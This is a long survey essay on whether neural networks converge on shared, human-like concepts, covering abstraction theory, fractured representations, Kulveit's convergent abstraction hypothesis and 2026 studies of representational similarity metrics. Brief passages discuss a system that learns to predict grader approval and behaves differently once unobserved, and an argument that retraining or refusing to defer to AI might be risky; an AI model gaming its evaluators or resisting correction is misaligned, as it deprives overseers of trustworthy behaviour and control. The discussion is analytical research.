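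In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman use a small grid world to show how much the choice of what an abstraction preserves matters. A state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a color and a counter. One action changes the color, with a penalty that depends on the current color, and a good player never takes it. They consider three abstractions, all of which drop the counter. An abstraction that preserves the action values has to keep the color and both positions, because the color affects how bad that action is. One that preserves the best action and its value keeps only the two positions, and one that preserves the best action alone keeps only the horizontal position.

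Even the strictest definition depends on the reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that has to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. An abstraction can discard the agent's sideways position and still preserve the full dynamics in the sense defined above, because the agent can predict its rewards and progress without knowing that position.

These results show what an agent can ignore without loss, but they don't show that a neural network will ignore it in practice, because an abstraction that merges nothing also satisfies all five definitions.

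### Models that are accurate only where it matters

Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment, which predicts rewards and next states. The usual practice is to train the model to predict as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to require only that it give the right answers in the calculations for which the agent will use it. The basic calculation is

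$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $A$ is the action it chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, $v$ is a function that gives each state a value, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every combination of the two.

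Suppose that when the robot speeds through a crossing, it injures a pedestrian 1% of the time, startles one 9% and affects nobody 90%. If $v$ gives all three outcomes a value of 10, a model that puts the chance of injury at 0% or at 50% still produces the correct average of 10. If $v$ gives injury a value of −90 and the other two outcomes 10, the correct average is 9, and the model has to put the chance of injury at exactly 1% to produce it. But it can still be completely wrong about how often pedestrians are startled.

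Each additional policy or function can rule out some models. Grimm and colleagues prove that in an environment with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions in which a model can vary. With 10 states and 2 actions, an unconstrained model can vary in 180 dimensions. Two policies and 5 functions reduce this to at most 100, while two policies and 10 functions leave only the true model.

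This supports the multitask argument of Huh and colleagues, in which every added task narrows the choice of representations. It also shows that the variety of the tasks matters more than their number. Pinning down the true model takes as many independent functions as there are states, and a function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds nothing. A thousand tasks that all score a weighted sum of parcels delivered and fuel used would supply only two independent value functions for any given policy.

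Limited capacity strengthens the case for the objective. Grimm and colleagues prove that when models are too simple to describe everything, the one that best predicts the next state may give wrong values, even if another equally simple model would give the right ones. They argue that this helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. Wentworth argues that natural abstractions save computation, but an agent can save even more by not modeling what doesn't affect its reward.

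### Identical outputs from differently organized networks

Even two networks that do exactly the same thing may have different concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's color, so the picture records the network's behavior on every possible input. The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

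Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures without a set target. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and an algorithm mutated and combined the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues took the networks behind three of the results (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and converted them into a standard layered form without changing what they computed. They then trained new networks of the same form, starting from random weights, to reproduce each picture using stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the error. Their pictures looked virtually identical to the originals.

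They were very different inside. In the original skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The copy shows no symmetry until the output layer, so it seems to have learned the two sides of the face separately. Changing a single weight in the original can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, and changing one weight in the original apple network swings the stem. In the copies, changing a single weight usually distorts the picture or alters several features at once.

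Kumar and colleagues call the copies' representations *fractured*, because one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesize that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, perhaps even in large models. As a sign of this, they report that the language model GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but they point out that it could have either one procedure for addition or separate procedures that now cover more cases. A model with a fractured concept of injury could likewise pass every test, but if further training corrected how it treats injuries to adults, the correction might not carry over to injuries to children.

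Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copies might be well organized along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Redrawing the skull copy's activity along its main directions of variation made it only slightly tidier, and changing the copy's weights in random directions still distorted the picture. Copies built from a standard type of neuron, instead of the mix of unusual types in the other networks, were fractured too.

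The objection about scale is harder to answer. Each network learned only one picture, and a network trained to draw millions of skulls might well learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues leave this to future experiments. Architecture also matters, since *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent does reach well-organized solutions within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity.

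It is also hard to say how much of the difference comes from the objective. The Picbreeder networks grew gradually from small ones under a different algorithm, and people chose which to keep. People tend to like symmetry, so it is not surprising that the weights of these networks control changes that people can name. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley that separates some of these factors. When the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce a fixed picture, without people choosing, it produced larger networks than the Picbreeder originals. This suggests that having a target matters more than the algorithm, although size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

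The comparison does establish that identical behavior does not prove identical concepts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the gap in causal terms: two representations can agree on everything observed but disagree when someone intervenes. The difference can also affect later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares networks with the same outputs and reports that the well-organized ones are less likely to lose what they have learned when they train on something new.

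### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed which concepts an AI would share with humans in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's attempt to locate their main disagreement. Yudkowsky expects noticeable overlap in concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had a distinct concept of electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least in *reflective* concepts, which involve the thinker's own make-up.

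Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". People call something easy if understanding it takes little effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and "easiness isn't in the environment". The AI might instead classify problems by which of several methods work on them. He adds that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs, will stay recognizable as AI improves, but that an advanced AI will replace human physics with something stranger. People have likewise replaced most of ancient Greek physics while keeping the concept of a dog. On this view, an advanced AI might discard even the concept of an electron, though it would probably keep the concept of injury.

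Yudkowsky's distinction matters for alignment because he thinks human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are heavily reflective. He suggests identifying reflective concepts by looking for a step in the definition where the boundary depends on the thinker's internals. He says most people miss such steps because they project the boundary onto the world. A reply in the discussion lists "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as ones that aren't. When another participant asked why human values are considered reflective, the answer was that people care a great deal about their own experiences, such as pain and delight, and about controlling their futures.

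By this standard, value-relevant concepts are mixed. A fracture is a fact about a bone, but whether an injury is serious depends partly on how much it hurts. Consent likewise depends partly on a person's state of mind.

The best reply, which resembles the one about two players on one grid, is that what goes on inside people is part of the environment of any AI that has to predict them. One participant argues that such an AI would explicitly represent human values, including those people profess but don't act on, because people's ideas about themselves affect what they do. Wentworth partly agreed in a reply a year and a half later in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thinks "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for predicting people, but that an AI would use it very differently than people do. A probe might then find the concept, and its coverage might be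 good, even though the AI based its own decisions on something else.

A system's reward can also favor a proxy for the intended concept. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, argues that a system scored on exams might do better by predicting which answers the grader will accept than by reasoning about what the questions mean. Another participant adds that while a real person is there to approve or object, a system can predict that person's reactions using any concepts that work. Once nobody is watching, "would a person accept this?" can only refer to the system's internal stand-in for a person, which training may never have tested in such conditions. A skeptic replies that this is the general problem of handling unfamiliar situations and has little to do with alien concepts. The skeptic is right that a system with human-like concepts could fail in the same way, but a system that had learned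 only to predict approval would have no separate concept of harm to use instead.

Wentworth thinks there is about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts. Yudkowsky suspects that more of their disagreement is about training. He doubts that current methods could reliably make an AI pursue the intended concept, even if the AI had a concept close enough to it.

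## The case that shared data and training produce the convergence

The triage network and the insurer's network may form similar concepts of injury simply because they learned from the same photographs and probably have similar components and training methods. On this view, the convergence is real but depends on what the learners share. The training objective is only one factor, along with the data, the senses and the architecture. If one of these changes, the agreement may weaken or disappear.

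### Convergence as in evolution

Jan Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares the way concepts form to the evolution of body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike, although their ancestors were very different. All needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of water favors the same shape. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. The shark's shape is therefore widespread but *contingent*, meaning it depends on something that could have been otherwise.

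Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, expects concepts to converge too if learners have similar data, pressures and goals, and if only a limited range of solutions works.

The strongest pressure Kulveit names is compression. Computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from describing its data in fewer bits. Suppose a hospital records 20 yes-or-no features for each of 1,000 broken wrists, which takes 20,000 bits. If each wrist differs from a typical broken wrist in exactly two features, the hospital can describe the typical wrist once, in 20 bits, and record which two features differ in each case. There are 190 possible pairs, so each pair takes 8 bits to identify, and the total falls to 8,020 bits. Any learner that has to store these records has a reason to form the concept "broken wrist".

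Representing the world as objects greatly compresses its description. An exact description of an apple's atoms has about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a learner often needs only the apple's position and momentum. Arithmetic is a reusable compression, because a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for sheep and coins.

Compression alone doesn't determine which concepts a learner forms, because the learner also saves bits by discarding whatever its objective doesn't reward. The triage network and the insurer's network may therefore keep different distinctions even under equal pressure to compress.

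Kulveit's other ingredient is a shared environment, which has several layers. He illustrates them by asking which concepts visiting aliens would share with people. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they should also share |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | Arithmetic, geometry, causes, approximate objects |
| A similar scale (meters, seconds and kilograms) and similar ways of acting | Liquids, containers, tools, agents, markets |
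| Study of Earth, or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Concepts also depend on the senses, since a learner that relies on sonar will form some concepts that a learner with a camera doesn't. Consent and honesty presumably belong with promises in the last row. If so, agreement about them depends on contact with people or their records, not just on physics.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar view in neuroscience. An organism's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense, understand and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red. An artificial network's architecture, training data and objective set the corresponding limits. Bosch and colleagues expect partial agreement, with some systems sharing some representations. For instance, sonar, sight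 and touch can all reveal a solid obstacle, so very different animals may represent one. Even Huh and colleagues accept that similar tasks and data may explain why artificial networks resemble brains.

### Classifiers trained at several resolutions

Kulveit's main example of a contingent concept comes from image classification. An ordinary classifier labels a photograph of an apple as an apple, as people do. But an experimenter can search for tiny changes to the pixels that make the classifier confidently label it a toaster, while people still see an apple with faint noise. The classifier's concept matches the human one on natural photographs, but it isn't robust.

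Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that the mismatch arises from how classifiers learn. People learn to recognize a cat from a stream of views at different distances, angles and levels of blur, with their eyes constantly moving, whereas a classifier learns from labeled, fixed grids of pixels.

To narrow this gap, Fort and Lakshminarayanan made versions of each 32-pixel-wide picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. They added noise and small changes in position, contrast and color, enlarged all four versions to the same size, and trained a classifier to label them together. They also combined the predictions of several layers, which helps because altering a picture of a dog so that the last layers classify it as a car often leaves the middle layers still responding to a dog.

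They then searched for changes that would move a picture from one class to another, and the results made sense to people. The search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. It turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky, and a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. When they started from a plain gray image, the search produced recognizable objects with the multi-resolution classifier but only noise-like patterns with an ordinary one. Kulveit concludes that learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if their architecture makes them deal with several scales.

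The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. To make the cloud and elephant pictures, Fort and Lakshminarayanan let each color value change by up to half its full range, 16 times the standard limit in tests of robustness. Even within the standard limit, the classifier is easy to fool. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the standard tests missed weaknesses because of the added randomness and the method of combining layers. Under their stronger tests, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 62% to 11% on a set with 10 classes, and from 48% to 14% on a set with 100. Some of the changes that fooled the classifier made sense to people, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating recognizable changes as a sign of robustness.

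Ordinary classifiers can also yield recognizable pictures with a different search method. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained some from seven standard classifiers by searching for changes at many resolutions at once. The recognizable mountain may therefore be partly due to the search method, so it is hard to say how much the multi-resolution training changed the concept itself.

The comparison still counts against the view that the objective alone fixes the concepts. Both kinds of classifier learned to predict the same sort of labels, yet the same search from a gray image gave very different results for the two. The comparison also supports Kulveit's warning about fragility more strongly than he intended, because even the improved classifier lost most of its accuracy under a better search.

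### Data that people have already selected

Almost any evidence of convergence is hard to interpret because people shape the data that models learn from. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people point them at things they find worth photographing. Medical scans are labeled with the diagnostic categories of human medicine. Writers describe what interests them, using the categories of their own languages.

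One critic of universality argues that when a vision model and a language model agree about cars, their agreement reflects what is common to how people photograph cars and how people write about them. The pictures and text used in training are overlapping samples of what people put online, so they aren't independent views of the world. Agreement among models trained on them can't show that every intelligence would form the same concepts.

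Suppose nurses photograph only the injuries that need treatment, and two hospitals train neural networks on these photographs. Neither network receives a picture of a bruise that heals untreated, so both may form a concept of injury that excludes such bruises. The networks would agree because of what the nurses chose to photograph, and a similarity score could not reveal the omission if the test photographs came from the same nurses.

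*The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this difficulty to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, we can't tell from its causes alone whether it represents dogs or "dogs or dimly lit horses". Finding the same state in a second system doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Both hospital networks could likewise have a state that represents injury, or one that represents whatever nurses photograph. The paper concludes that the evidence fits the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is much weaker than the claim that they converge on reality.

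The mathematics behind the Platonic representation hypothesis doesn't rule out this weaker reading. *Reality and Practice* (2026) points out that the idealized learner of Huh and colleagues converges on how often things occur together in the process that generates its data. Suppose the earlier value of about 3 for ambulance and siren is correct for a city street. Emergencies make up a larger share of a news archive, so ambulances might appear in 5% of all its moments and in 50% of those near a siren, which gives $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Two such learners trained on the archive would both arrive at 2.3, so they would agree with each other but be wrong about the street.

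This argument limits what the evidence can prove, but it doesn't show that learners with other data would disagree. Models that learn from human data will probably acquire many human concepts, which is still a practical reason for optimism, but only as long as developers keep training them this way.

### Broader data and the scales of physics

A defender of universality can reply that models should converge more as their training data broaden. A model trained only on street photographs will differ from one trained only on satellite images, but the two should become more alike if both learn from street photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. On this account, narrow models differ only because their data were too narrow.

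The critic answers that even a collection of everything people have measured is limited to what people can measure and choose to record. The critic also doubts that data from many scales would fit into a single representation, because physicists' theories at different scales don't join smoothly.

Ray optics, for example, treats light as traveling along lines, and wave optics should reduce to it as the wavelength approaches zero. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, but the real pattern is a set of fine fringes along the curve. Physicists need special approximations to derive the fringes from wave optics, and they use the rays to explain the overall shape. The boundary between quantum and classical mechanics presents similar difficulties.

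Even describing a gas, the standard example of a system with a natural latent, involves choices. To define its entropy by counting microscopic states, physicists divide a continuous range of states into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix their size. The critic concludes that a learner with data from every scale might learn a patchwork of representations, each useful within its own range.

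The physics is a good reason to doubt that there is one unified representation, but a weaker reason to expect learners to disagree. Two learners with the same broad data could arrive at the same patchwork, much as physicists in different countries use the same collection of theories. The critic also accepts that convergence may hold at the scales that matter to people, and injury, consent and honesty are all concepts at those scales. For these concepts, the more serious problem is that people select the data.

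### How to tell the positions apart

Several readers of Kulveit's essay objected that his hypothesis is hard to distinguish from natural abstraction. Wings evolved repeatedly because physics permits only a few ways to fly, so "similar pressures" and "the structure of the world" may describe the same process. One reader added that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal.

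The positions differ if agreement requires more than those universal pressures. Kulveit counts natural latents as an important source of convergence, but he doesn't think they determine which concepts a particular learner will use, or whether those concepts will persist if the architecture, objective or optimization changes. Researchers can test this by comparing capable models that differ in only one of these conditions and receive enough information to form the concept.

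| Position | Only the objective changes | Only the architecture or data selection changes |
|---|---|---|
| The world fixes the concepts | Differences shrink as models improve | Differences shrink as models improve |
| The objective fixes the concepts | Differences persist | Differences are small |
| Shared conditions produce the convergence | Differences persist if the objectives favor different distinctions | Differences persist if the change matters to the concept |

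Bosch and colleagues propose examining the differences between systems' representations. If all systems approach one best representation, the remaining differences should be errors peculiar to each system, but if representations are adapted to circumstances, the differences should follow a pattern that the circumstances explain. They report such patterns in animals, people and networks. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, speakers of different languages need to distinguish different sounds, and many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

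Much of this evidence is inconclusive. Shrimp and people receive different information, and every version of the universality claim allows for differences in that case. The classifiers' preference for texture is more relevant, because shape is available in the same photographs. But a defender of the claim can say that these classifiers were too weak or too narrow, and models with the same weakness could well make the same mistakes. A patterned difference that persists as models improve would be stronger evidence against the claim.

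Bosch and colleagues expect such differences to persist, and say that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not have human representations. They don't think arguments about unlimited capacity help explain actual species. However, universality is a claim about what happens as systems become more capable, so present differences can't refute it unless we also measure how those differences change with scale.

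### Why the concept of goodness matters most

Kulveit thinks the practical importance of the distinction is clearest for the concept of goodness. He reports that Claude Opus 3, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, has led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to such systems is more likely to turn out well. Refusing to do so, or retraining the systems, might even be risky, because people could push them away from goodness toward narrower human aims.

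If the concept converges only under particular conditions, Kulveit thinks the situation is far more fragile. The model's concept of good might agree with the human one in very many cases, as an ordinary classifier's concept of an apple does. The model might even be genuinely good in its present role. But if people relied on its concept to steer powerful systems, strong optimization could find the cases where the two concepts differ. Kulveit therefore worries about adding more reinforcement learning after a model's initial training. He says he doesn't know which situation holds, and ordinary conversations with a model are unlikely to settle it, since the two concepts would agree in most of them.

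One reader guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, though it might still be useful for predicting human behavior. Another argued that human moral instincts are adaptations of a social primate, so human cultures might converge on similar ideas of goodness that intelligent, colony-living insects would not share. Someone replied that having a concept doesn't require having the matching instinct, since people are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet they have concepts of both. By the same reasoning, a language model could learn the human concept of goodness from text without acquiring human instincts.

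## What kind of agreement between models has been measured

All three positions are explanations of why models converge, but the evidence for convergence is mostly similarity scores, and two models can score high without sharing a concept. In the best-known result, Huh and colleagues found that better language models are more similar to vision models in which inputs they represent as close together. Several groups re-examined this result in 2026. They studied many of the same models but disagreed about what the models share.

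### Agreement by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* starts by estimating the score that two unrelated models would get. The estimate comes from shuffling the captions so that each picture gets a random one and computing the score again. Any agreement that remains has nothing to do with what the pictures show.

The chance level of mutual kNN is about 0.01 in this comparison, whatever the models' width. For CKA it can be much higher. If two layers output pure noise and have far more neurons than there are inputs, the vectors for any two different inputs are about equally dissimilar, while each vector is perfectly similar to itself. Both layers' tables of similarities then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the tables look alike. CKA is about 0.5 by chance when each layer has as many independent neurons as there are inputs, and about 0.89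 when it has eight times as many. Neurons in real models are correlated, which lowers the chance level, but it still tends to rise with width. Larger models are usually wider, so their CKA can rise even if their representations are no more alike.

Depth also inflates scores. Many researchers, including Huh and colleagues, report the highest score over all pairs of layers, because they rarely know which layers correspond. Deeper models have more pairs, which raises the expected maximum even if the layers are no more similar, just as the highest roll averages about 4.5 with two dice and 5.8 with ten. In a simulation with purely random layers, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

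The proposed correction repeats the whole procedure, including the search over layers, for many random shuffles. It sets a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and then rescales the original score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a score below the threshold becomes 0.

The paper applies this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbors but not on how close they are. *Revisiting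 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that models converge only on local neighborhoods, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is weak support for global convergence, but it doesn't rule it out.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why models can share neighbors without sharing distances. In their account, each thing has a few attributes out of a large set, and a model represents it as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. Things that share many attributes end up close together in any model that detects those attributes, but the distances can differ because each model has its own weights. The triage network and the insurer's network might both place a burned arm near a cut hand, even if the insurer's network gives far more weight to whether an injury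 needs surgery.

Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that chance fully explains why wider models have higher CKA. A wider layer has room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less with one another and the models may really become more alike. Bangachev and colleagues extracted these directions from 30 models and found that they were closer to perpendicular in the wider ones. This suggests that part of the width effect is real, but researchers still have to subtract the part that remains after shuffling.

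### Larger comparison sets

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, one may be the other's nearest neighbor in both a vision model and a language model because nothing else in the set is closer. Among a million pictures, the nearest neighbor in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbor in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

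They kept the original 1,024 items and enlarged the set in which the models look for neighbors, first to a million Wikipedia pictures and then to 15 million pictures from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The models' agreement on the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and on the single nearest neighbor from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower scores are still far above chance, but two models with the same representation would agree no matter how large the set was. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the set, always equaling 1% of the items.

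Agreement fell much less between models with the same kind of input. As the set grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbor for 59% to 62% of captions, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45% of pictures. DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less than the two sizes of DINOv2 did, but no same-input pair lost more than about half of its agreement, whereas the agreement between pictures and text fell about fiftyfold. DINOv2 and CLIP have different training objectives, so in this test a difference in objective reduced fine-grained agreement much less than the difference between pictures and text did. However, this is only one pair of models, and their training data also differed.

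Koepke and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop. It persisted with larger models, with other model families, and when they reselected the best layers for each set size. Captions of about 500 words raised the scores but didn't prevent the drop.

The apparent benefit of more capable language models also depended on the size of the set. With ten neighbors, it was clear among 1,024 items and vanished among a million, but it returned when the neighbors made up 1% of the larger set. A separate test with the original 1,024 items extended the comparison to 55 language models, including recent ones. When capability was measured by four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the recent models' agreement with DINOv2 fell below the older models' trend and leveled off. The trend partly continued when capability was measured in two ways closer to predicting text. Only the language model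 varied in this test, so it doesn't show what happens when vision models improve as well.

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, which contains 1,000 classes of photographs, to separate coarse from fine structure. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with 12 language models that received detailed captions, and took the agreement between pairs of vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA. CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions in which the inputs vary most, whereas the RSA they used compares the rank order of all distances. The RSA score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only the three main directions of each model, but 0.55 with all directions. Pairs of models with the same kind of input lost almost no agreement when the remaining directions were included, so those directions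 were not just noise.

Most of these results fit the conclusion that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. However, within a single class, such as photographs of one breed of dog, their RSA reached 77% to 85% of the vision ceiling, a larger share than across all classes together. The models therefore don't always disagree most about the most similar pictures.

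Neighbor scores can also fall because one caption can fit many pictures, which is unrelated to how the models organize their inputs. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated pictures for each caption, a picture's nearest neighbors were often other pictures with the same caption, while the nearest captions belonged to different pictures. Agreement on ten neighbors fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66.

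### Relations and distances

The finding that models converge locally but not globally relies on comparing mutual kNN, a local score, with CKA, a global one. But CKA also depends on how similar the inputs are to each other within each model, while mutual kNN depends only on which inputs are nearest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global score that doesn't require distances to match.

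The new score uses a *minimum spanning tree*, which connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length. One way to build the tree is to go through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

In the example of the two invented models and six photographs, model A's tree links the cut hand to the burned arm, the arm to the cracked cup, the cup to the dented car, the car to the picnic, and the picnic to the party. Model B's tree links the hand to the arm, the arm to the picnic, the picnic to the party, the party to the cup, and the cup to the car. The trees share three of their five links (hand to arm, cup to car, and picnic to party), so their score is 0.6.

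You et al. applied this score to 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected for chance by shuffling. Every pair scored above chance, and the overlap generally rose with model capability. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods to global structure.

They then required shared neighbors and shared links to have similar lengths as well. Each shared relation received a weight of

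$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and $\tau$ here sets how strict the requirement is. With $\tau = 1$, a relation that is twice as long in one model as in the other counts half. With $\tau = 0.01$, even a difference of 1% reduces its weight to about 0.37.

| Strictness | Neighbor score that remains | Tree score that remains |
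|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter requirement lowers the scores, so the drop alone proves little. More informatively, the increase in scores with model capability also became weaker, for both neighbors and trees. This suggests that better models agree more about which inputs are related, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those inputs are.

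### An ordering of the criteria

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies reached different conclusions partly because they tested different claims. The paper orders the criteria for agreement by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first must also meet the second. The table lists the main criteria, starting with the strongest, for the case where agreement must be exact.

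| What must be the same in both models | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The convergence that Huh and colleagues derived for idealized learners |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | A CKA of 1 |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | An RSA of 1, if it uses rank correlation |
| Each input's $k$ nearest neighbors | A mutual kNN of 1 |
| The links of the spanning tree | A tree overlap of 1 |

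The order of all distances determines both the neighbor sets and the spanning tree, but two models can match on one of these and differ on the other. They can also match on both and still have a low CKA, for instance if one model shortens long distances more than short ones without changing their order. Shi and colleagues prove that two contrastive objectives can produce this kind of difference in an idealized setting. But in 136 pairs of actual vision and language models, allowing for such a distortion explained almost none of the mismatch that remained after a simple linear adjustment. The order of distances also differs between those models.

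Huh and colleagues' theory predicts that models agree on all distances, which is the strongest criterion. Most of their evidence concerns agreement on neighbors, one of the weaker criteria, so it is consistent with the prediction but can't establish it.

Shi and colleagues also object to the inference that Koepke and colleagues draw from larger sets. A picture's tenth-nearest neighbor is much closer among a million pictures than among a thousand, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, median agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But scores for 10 and 100 neighbors nearly matched when the neighbors made up the same fraction of the set. This is a good reason not to compare scores from sets of different sizes directly. It doesn't undermine the conclusion that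 vision and language models agree less about fine distinctions, especially since agreement between models with the same kind of input fell less in both studies.

Their objection to the spanning-tree result is stronger. The tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbor, so tree overlap partly measures the same thing as the neighbor score for $k = 1$. In the six-photograph example, all three shared links join nearest neighbors. Among the actual models, about 88% of the shared links did. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues found no clear evidence that they increase with model size. The high correlation (0.968) that You and colleagues report between tree overlap and mutual kNN is therefore less surprising, and the evidence for growing global agreement is weaker.

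Another objection is that when researchers report the highest score over all layers, the correction for chance depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced the highest score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are about 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model looks less similar to the vision model even if the increase in its raw score was real.

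This happened in one of the four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested, LLaMA-1, where the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The correction removed most of the trend in two other families and made little difference for Pythia (0.93 before and 0.89 after). When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

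Their own results also show that these trends are fragile. Two of the families had only three model sizes. In another family, BLOOMZ, the middle-layer trends for both CKA and mutual kNN turned from strongly positive to strongly negative when they normalized the representations without first limiting extreme values, as earlier studies had done. Extrapolating any of these trends to future models is therefore risky.

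### Agreement before training

Shuffling corrects for chance, but models can agree for uninteresting reasons that shuffling doesn't remove. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA between trained models was 0.612, and it rose to 0.864 when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. Chance agreement due to width probably doesn't fully explain this rise, because overlap among the five nearest neighbors was also higher without training (0.592 versus 0.435).

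Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' similar architecture. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, so two similarly worded questions may well produce similar activity in both networks. Shuffling the questions destroys this agreement, so the correction would count it as real even though neither network has learned anything. Comparisons between pictures and captions are less vulnerable to this problem, because a photograph of a burn and the word "burn" share no surface features.

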